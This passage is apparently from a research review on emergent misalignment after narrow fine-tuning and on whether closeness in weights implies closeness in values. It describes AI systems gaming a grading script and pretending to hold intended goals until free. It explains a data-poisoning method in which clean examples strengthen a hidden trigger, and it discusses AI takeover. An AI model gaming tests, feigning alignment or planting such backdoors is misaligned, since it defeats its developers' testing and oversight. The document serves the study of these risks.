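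Zhang and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the model's internal states in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test prompts. They could reconstruct the shifts on test prompts from those on training prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. The shifts were more similar for test prompts that the original model represented more like the training prompts.

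Nadaf also measured how the loss curves along the weight directions that the three misaligned models share, and found no unusual flatness that would let the weights move freely. If the loss rises as the distance from a minimum to the power k, an ordinary minimum has k = 2 and a flatter one has a higher k. Nadaf measured k = 2.00, using a method that correctly returned 4.00 on an artificial example built to have that value.

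The total curvature was 6.92 times that of random directions, so a step of the same length raises this loss about seven times as much as a random one. A random step must be 2.6 times as long to raise the loss equally. This difference is mild compared with the worst-case directions discussed earlier, and it gives no sign of an abrupt rise close to the original weights. Nadaf did not test whether the directions of harmless fine-tuning are just as steep.

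All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model, fine-tuned with low-rank adapters. Fine-tuning a model of that size on insecure code causes little misalignment. The measurements may not explain the much stronger effect in GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1.

### The disputed phase transition

In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour during training, similar to a phase transition. They linked it to a sudden change in the direction the weights were moving. Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a dataset of risky financial advice.

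Their test takes the adapter's weights v at three moments, five steps apart, and computes the cosine similarity between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t). On a straight path, the two differences point in opposite directions and the value is −1. If the path doubles back on itself, the value is +1.

Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment and saw a spike in this measure around step 200 of the first training phase. But the spike did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it did not recur when they later misaligned the model again. The measure went up and down throughout training, whether the model was getting better or worse.

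Nadaf objects that they did not compare these values with those expected by chance. The misalignment scores they compare with the spike also appear to come from a different adapter set-up, which weakens the evidence for a mismatch in timing. Still, the failure to find a recurring transition is a reason to doubt that a turn in the weights is a general sign of misalignment.

A sharp turn in the path that training takes through weight space would in any case be weak evidence about whether behaviour changes smoothly, because the path can turn sharply even where behaviour changes gradually with the weights. Park and colleagues' malice scores are more direct evidence of how fast behaviour changes, and they support a rapid rise without showing a discontinuity.

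### How easily it reverses

Earlier work had found that a little good data quickly repairs a misaligned model. Rao and colleagues at first saw the same result. After only 40 examples of safe financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers much less often, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again.

They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they shortened the safe answers to a similar length, the model's apparent immunity disappeared, and they could misalign it again. They conclude that the rapid repair was largely an effect of answer length. Nadaf interprets the results more narrowly, arguing that matching the lengths removed the immunity but not the misalignment itself, and that the uneven lengths were in the safe answers Rao and colleagues generated, not in the datasets of earlier studies.

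Nadaf's reading seems closer to the evidence. The experiments support the view that a model can move back and forth between the two behaviours, and cast doubt on claims that either is permanent. They also show how much a superficial property of the data can matter, since answer length has nothing to do with whether advice is safe.

A model can have a low rate of harmful answers even though its weights have not returned to a safe region. Nadaf edited the weights of a misaligned model to remove the reckless-writer directions. The same injected dose as before then brought the misalignment back, and about 97% of the direction had re-formed inside the space that the edit had cleared.

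Methods for preventing misalignment during training can also stop working. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes in internal features linked to misalignment. The penalty worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned with further training.

### Blending misaligned models

The evidence suggests that independently trained misaligned models change in similar ways. If the changes were unrelated, a blend of two such models might well be harmless. Nadaf compared models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. After removing what such shifts have in common for trivial reasons, Nadaf found that the models' internal states had moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study that also found shared directions in the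 weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

To first order, any blend of two models that have both shifted by s along one direction has also shifted by s, since (1 − λ)s + λs = s. Interpolating between two such misaligned models should therefore give misaligned models all the way. Blending an aligned model with a fraction λ of a misaligned one gives a shift of λs, again to first order, so harmful answers should be rare at small λ and then rise steeply, as in the dose experiment.

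In a related test, Nadaf added together adapters trained on four kinds of bad data, without further training, and measured the average rise in the log-probability of harmful answers. A single adapter raised it by roughly 118 nats, so four independent effects would have added up to about 470. The merged model raised it by 115.6 nats, less than three of the four adapters did alone. The effects did not accumulate, probably because each adapter already produces most of the possible change.

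Training one model on all four kinds of data, with the same total amount of text, gave 128.2 nats, while training on a mixture of harmless data from four domains gave 115.2. The measure therefore mostly reflects changes that any fine-tuning causes, and it cannot be used to determine whether the merged model would answer questions harmfully. However, a judge found 26.9% of answers misaligned after joint training on the bad mixture and only 1.0% after joint training on the harmless one.

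Nadaf also tried removing the reckless-writer component from the weight changes of the misaligned models, but this did not reduce their misalignment. That component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, about as much as a random component of the same kind would.

### How large the weight change is

Published lengths for these weight changes are scarce, so the size of the change is clearer by other measures.

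Training very few parameters can be enough to misalign a model. Rao and colleagues misaligned a 14-billion-parameter model with a single rank-1 adapter, although an unusually large scaling factor increased the adapter's effect on the weights.

The change is also small when measured by the amount of training. DeepSeek-V3.1 began to diverge after eight steps, or about 1,000 examples, and Qwen2.5-7B did so after 14 to 16 steps on medical data. Models of this kind learn from trillions of tokens in pretraining.

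The closest comparison for step length is Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning of a Qwen model on answers to harmful requests, which moved the model by 0.071 and quickly destroyed its refusals. Emergent misalignment may need a longer step, because its training data is about something else, while Chen and colleagues trained directly on harmful behaviour.

An experiment with GPT-4o suggests that broad misalignment depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default value. The model still learned 97.7% of the coding task, but the gap in alignment shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points. The weights probably moved much less, but nobody outside OpenAI can check because the company does not release them. If so, the model can learn the narrow task with a smaller change in weights than the one that causes most of the broad misalignment.

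Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 analysis of fine-tuning in which alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. An overall measure of change in outputs, such as KL divergence, could therefore be similar for a model that had become dangerous and one that had only changed its style.

### When harmless data strengthens the effect

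In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that mixing harmless examples into a bad dataset can strengthen its effect. Their bad ("poisoned") examples all contain a trigger, such as a particular name or instruction, that is absent from the harmless ("clean") ones.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, some poisoned and some clean, and then asked it unrelated questions. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria of a task after being told that its only goal was to satisfy the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks, given the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant.

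| Training data | Misaligned answers under the grading-script instruction | Misaligned answers under the usual instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% poisoned | 6.7% | Close to the untrained model |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% | 4.5% |

Under the grading-script instruction, the untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. Replacing four-fifths of the poisoned data with clean data more than quadrupled the increase over that baseline, from 2.4 to 11.4 percentage points. Both increases are based on the highest rate reached during each run, averaged over three runs.

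The effect was stronger in an experiment on a harmless trait. A copy of the model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. A model fine-tuned on the combined lists answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for as many steps on Michael's lists alone had no effect.

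They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the training cannot separate their effects. A penalty on large changes favours linking the trait to the task, which is the more prominent feature. Ordinary questions do not involve the task, so the trait stays hidden. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. The strength of the trait on questions with the trigger is then

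L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The number q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, while a and c describe the penalties on using the task and the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L grows as follows.

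| Clean examples | Predicted strength of the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 76% |

L is zero without poisoned examples and 3% without clean ones, but with both it is 76%. The two effects are far from additive, even though the formula contains no jump. The contributions of two datasets add up in a single small step of gradient descent, but not necessarily over many steps, because each dataset changes the weights at which the other's gradients are computed.

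The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. In the grading-script experiment, the misalignment rate was 9.7% when the clean examples came from the general instruction dataset Alpaca and 6.0% when they were school mathematics problems. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example in the German experiment, the effect disappeared.

The language models had only 4 and 8 billion weights, and Clarke and colleagues designed the poisoned data themselves. The regression model also does not explain why a Gemma model learned German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data. But the same pattern appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where adding clean images raised the success rate of a hidden trigger from 9.8% to 60.5%. The pattern therefore does not seem to depend on language models or low-rank adapters.

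A developer who tests a batch of data by fine-tuning on it separately can therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. The grading-script examples looked almost harmless alone, and even after they were mixed with other data, a test under the usual instruction would have missed the problem.

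## Whether closeness in weights implies closeness in values

The experiments so far compare what networks do on inputs that researchers chose. Some people worry more about a system's values, meaning the outcomes it would bring about if it could choose among a great many. A simple way to represent values is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. A system that optimises for it searches for the outcome with the highest number.

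### The claim that values are fragile

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a future controlled by something with almost all of them could be worthless if just one were missing. Something that lacked boredom might repeat a single ideal experience forever, and something that did not care about contact with reality might leave people in machines that only simulate a good life. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this argument in *An even deeper atheism* (2024).

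Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover*, published later in 2024, states the claim more generally. If two agents have slightly different values, a future that one optimises very intensely will be worth little to the other. The intensity matters because agents that pursue similar goals mildly tend to act similarly.

Grace (2019), in *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, doubts that small errors in values are so harmful, because the usual illustrations involve a person who leaves an entire item off a list of human values, whereas a system that learns values from examples would make other kinds of mistakes. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that Yudkowsky's examples show only what happens when a component of value drops to zero, which implies little about smaller changes.

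For example, suppose a future has 100 units of resources, q of which go to the quality of experiences and v to their variety, and its value is √(q·v). The best split is 50 and 50. A system with slightly wrong values instead maximises q^(1−b)·v^b, with b slightly off from 0.5, and gives 100b units to variety.

| b | Units spent on variety | Value by the original formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
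| 0.45 | 45 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving variety out destroys all the value, as Yudkowsky feared, but undervaluing it by a tenth reduces the value by only 0.5%. This result depends on the formula, because if value were q + v, leaving variety out would not reduce the value at all.

### An argument for optimism

Someone who thinks that a small weight change leaves a network's values nearly intact could argue as follows:

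1. Networks with nearby weights behave alike on tested inputs.
2. Networks that behave alike on tested inputs behave alike on untested ones.
3. Networks that behave alike would bring about similar outcomes if they optimised hard.

Together these imply that networks with nearby weights have similar values in the sense that matters. Each step can fail separately.

### From weights to tested behaviour

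Most small changes to a model's weights do little harm, but a few do a lot. For example, the last layer of a reward model multiplies an internal vector by a list of weights to produce a single score. Reversing the signs of those weights reverses every preference the model has. If the list contains 4,096 of the model's 7 billion weights, and they are of typical size, the reversal changes the full weight vector by only 0.15% of its length. Shiromani measured changes of about that size for ordinary reinforcement learning.

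This objection is correct, but it weakens the argument only slightly, because the first premise matters only when someone wants to skip testing. A developer who has both networks can run them on the test inputs and compare the results, and a reversed reward model would fail the first test anyone gave it.

Altıntaş and colleagues found that changing one weight early in training can lead two networks to different solutions. They compared the networks after much further training, so this result is not a counterexample.

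### From tested to untested inputs

The second premise is harder to check. The fine-tuned BERT models described earlier had similar scores on ordinary questions but used different strategies, and their scores diverged on unusual sentences. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses a simpler case, in which a network has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. In many dimensions, the network can be right virtually all the time and still misclassify some points because its boundary between the spheres is slightly misshapen.

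Suppose the network's boundary has a radius of 1.15 in every direction except one, where the radius is 0.95. Points on the inner sphere near that direction fall outside the boundary, and the network misclassifies them. These points make up 17% of the inner sphere in three dimensions, but less than one part in 10^100 in 500 dimensions. Random testing in 500 dimensions would never find one, but someone who knew the direction could find one immediately.

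Grace raises the more worrying possibility that training could produce a model that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own. We could not then infer its values from its behaviour in tests.

The best reply to the concern about rare errors is that the two networks will almost never differ in use unless someone is looking for those errors. Grace also argues that learned approximations are usually good and that more data makes them better. For example, face generators hardly ever leave out the nose.

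Some evidence also suggests that changes in values are predictable. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* used the internal workings of models to predict how supervised fine-tuning and DPO would change their values. The predictions generally correlated with the actual changes, even for narrow training data whose effect on values was not obvious beforehand. The paper warns of possible confounders.

None of this addresses the worry about pretence, because a model that pretends chooses when to behave differently. Rarity is also little reassurance if the system itself searches for unusual options, the subject of the third premise.

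### From behaviour to optimised outcomes

Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track. Nearly all of them imply that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, because people developed them to fit the same everyday cases. They lead to completely different conclusions when taken to extremes.

Carlsmith's explanation draws on an idea called extremal Goodhart. Two utility functions may agree closely on familiar outcomes but diverge on the far larger set that a powerful optimiser searches. The outcome that scores highest on the slightly wrong function could then score no better than a random one on the right function.

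The amount of searching matters even if errors are very rare. Suppose a system picks the option it rates highest from a random selection. It judges all but one in a million options correctly, but rates that one, which is terrible, above everything else.

| Options compared | Chance of choosing a terrible one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

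Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument is not airtight, and that it needs a better account of when and why the two functions come apart. A simple bound supplies part of one. Let U be the true utility and V the proxy, the function that the system actually maximises. Suppose that V is within e of U for every outcome. If a is the best outcome according to U, and b is the best according to V, then

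U(b) ≥ V(b) − e ≥ V(a) − e ≥ U(a) − 2e.

The first step holds because V overrates b by at most e, the second because V rates b at least as high as a, and the third because V underrates a by at most e. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2e, however many outcomes the system compares.

For example, let e be 1, and let a and b have true utilities of 10 and 8.2. The proxy could rate them 9 and 9.2. The system would then choose b and lose 1.8, just under the limit of 2.

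Now add an outcome c with a true utility of −50, which the proxy rates at 20. The system chooses c and loses 60, even though the proxy is still within 1 of the true utility for a and b. The bound still holds, but e is now 70, so it allows a loss of up to 140 and is useless. The danger comes from outcomes where the proxy is far from the truth, and a tester who examined only a and b would not have found one.

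Two optimisers can also choose opposite outcomes that are almost equally good by either one's standards. If one maximises U = 0.51q + 0.49v and the other maximises V = 0.49q + 0.51v, each with 100 units to divide between quality (q) and variety (v), the first puts everything into quality and the second puts everything into variety. Under U, the first outcome is worth 51 and the second 49. A drastic difference in what two systems do is therefore weak evidence of fragility unless one also knows how much value is lost.

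*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research note from Dovetail, argues that if values resemble a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, a small change in its parameters should move the optimum only slightly. For example, if the true value is 100 − (x − 5)², aiming for x = 5.1 instead of 5 lowers it by 0.01. The linear example above is a limiting case, since a straight line is also convex, and there the optimum jumps from one end to the other while its value barely changes.

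According to the note, a non-trivial share of the approximate values an AI might acquire would probably be catastrophic under strong optimisation, and a non-trivial share would probably be good. It gives no estimate of either share.

The bound also shows that Grace's comparison with faces leaves out the effect of maximising. A face generator produces typical faces, while a maximiser would look for the image with the highest possible "face" score. Searching for the image that an image-recognition network responds to most strongly often gives a noisy pattern that no person would recognise. A commenter on Grace's 2019 post makes the same objection about ethics, predicting that any maximiser would find and exploit bugs in its model of human morality.

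Grace's better reply is that AI systems may not be maximisers. In the 2022 essay, Grace describes systems that reliably push towards a goal without taking every effective opportunity to achieve it. For instance, a system could run a company profitably without inventing technology to manipulate its customers' brains. If maximisers cause terrible side effects whenever their goals are slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to prefer milder systems, though Grace notes that they have less reason when the side effects fall on other people.

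Carlsmith is also unsure how much optimisation it takes for similar goals to lead to very different behaviour. Maximising paperclips, the standard example of an alien goal, is nothing like human values. It is much less clear how hard an AI would have to optimise before slightly distorted ideas of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty made it behave very differently from an AI with the right ones.

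Even a system with somewhat wrong values may do limited harm if people can correct it. In the 2019 post, Grace argues that the outcome depends on how quickly people can correct AI systems compared with how quickly those systems gain influence. A sudden takeover would leave no time for correction, but a gradual spread through the economy might leave enough. This reply accepts that the third premise could be false and relies on people to limit the consequences.

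### Close by which measure?

"Slightly different values" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a way to represent values and a way to measure the distance between them, because two value systems can be close by one measure and far apart by another.

Yudkowsky measured closeness in text. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he imagines an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and predicts that its value would fall off rapidly as someone mutated it. Flipping a single bit would change one part in 8,000. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the standard example of a small change, which is to put a minus sign in front of the whole specification, leading to the worst possible outcome. A similar slip reversed the reward in the GPT-2 incident.

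Adding a minus sign to the function U does not violate the 2e bound. If U runs from −100 to 100, U and −U differ by as much as 200, the largest difference possible on that scale. The length of an edit is a poor measure of the difference between two goals, since changing a weighting in the text from 0.50 to 0.51 and changing it from 0.50 to 9.50 both alter a single character.

Carlsmith compares classical and negative utilitarians, who share human genes, bodies and brain structures, and often the same blogs and ways of thinking. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care mainly about preventing suffering. Yet Carlsmith suggests that if each group pursued its goal to the limit, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would leave it empty. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI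 x-risk from variance in human values* reproduces the passage.

Carlsmith mentions genes only as one similarity among several, not as a measure of distance between values. He uses the comparison to ask whether the argument for fragility, if it is sound, would make people as dangerous to each other as it makes AI systems to people. The comparison is also a thought experiment about two philosophies, since no human has ever optimised the universe.

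Genes are only a loose analogy for weights. A comment on *The heritability of human values* describes the genome as biasing a person towards learning certain patterns in certain parts of the brain, though the person must still learn them. It compares this to an image network whose layers are already arranged before training. On that view, genes correspond to a network's layout and starting conditions, and what a person has learned corresponds to the trained weights. Two networks with the same layout and identical weights have therefore learned the same things, even though identical twins can disagree about ethics.

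Overall design is an even coarser measure of closeness. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* pictures the human species as a tiny dot in a vast space of possible minds. By this measure all people are close together, including the two kinds of utilitarian, so it can't show which people would like each other's ideal future.

Similarity in weights is better evidence of similar values than similarity in genes or design, but it can be unreliable. Reordering a network's neurons changes its weights a lot without affecting what it computes. Flipping the sign of a reward model's last layer is a small change to the weights, yet it reverses the model's values.

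Measuring the largest error over all outcomes the system could reach, as the 2e bound does, avoids these problems. But nobody can calculate that error for human values, because that would require knowing the true utility of every outcome.

Preserving a network's existing values, whatever they are, is an easier goal, and closeness in weights can guarantee a limit on how much they change. Suppose a network scores outcomes, and its score has a Lipschitz constant of K in the weights for every possible input, tested or not. A step of length s then changes each score by at most K·s, so a system that picks the outcome with the highest new score gets one whose old score is at most 2K·s below the old maximum. The fine-tuning run that destroyed a Qwen model's refusals had a length of 0.071. For a scoring network, the loss from a step of that length would be at most 0.14 points if K were 1, but up to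 142 if K were 1,000.

Closeness in weights therefore implies closeness in values for a small enough step, at least in networks without the jumps found in mixture-of-experts models. How small the step must be is unknown, because the provable upper bounds on K for large networks are far too high to be useful. The guarantee also applies only to systems that choose by a score, and a chat model has no single such score.

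### Whether similar minds would converge

Fragility is a claim about two fixed sets of values. A separate claim is that two people, or two AI systems, that start with similar values would end up with different ones after thinking them through. Carlsmith points out that either claim can be true without the other. Many different minds might converge on one set of values after enough reflection, even if small differences in those final values would be disastrous. Or people might never fully agree, but be quite happy with each other's ideal futures.

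*Are Values Robust?* describes the hopeful possibility as a "broad basin of attraction" around an ideal set of human values. Here "basin" means a range of starting points from which reflection would lead to the same values, not a region of weight space as it did earlier.

Carlsmith calls robust convergence in values among humans a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People who want to maximise pleasure, for instance, might settle on slightly different ideas of the best pleasure, and each might then find the others' perfect world worthless. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect such drift in AI systems. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which help correct it, but no similar feedback corrects a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere.

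Grace draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same uncertainty. If different people would reach different values on reflection, or if one person could reach different values depending on how the reflection went, then human values are a region rather than a single point. Leaving the future to an AI with values inside that region would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to another person. A slightly misaligned AI might even have the values that the same person would have reached by reflecting on another day.

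For neural networks, reflection would be more like further training from nearby starting points than like a comparison of two finished networks. The experiments of that kind described earlier gave mixed results, and none tested whether two models' values became more or less similar.
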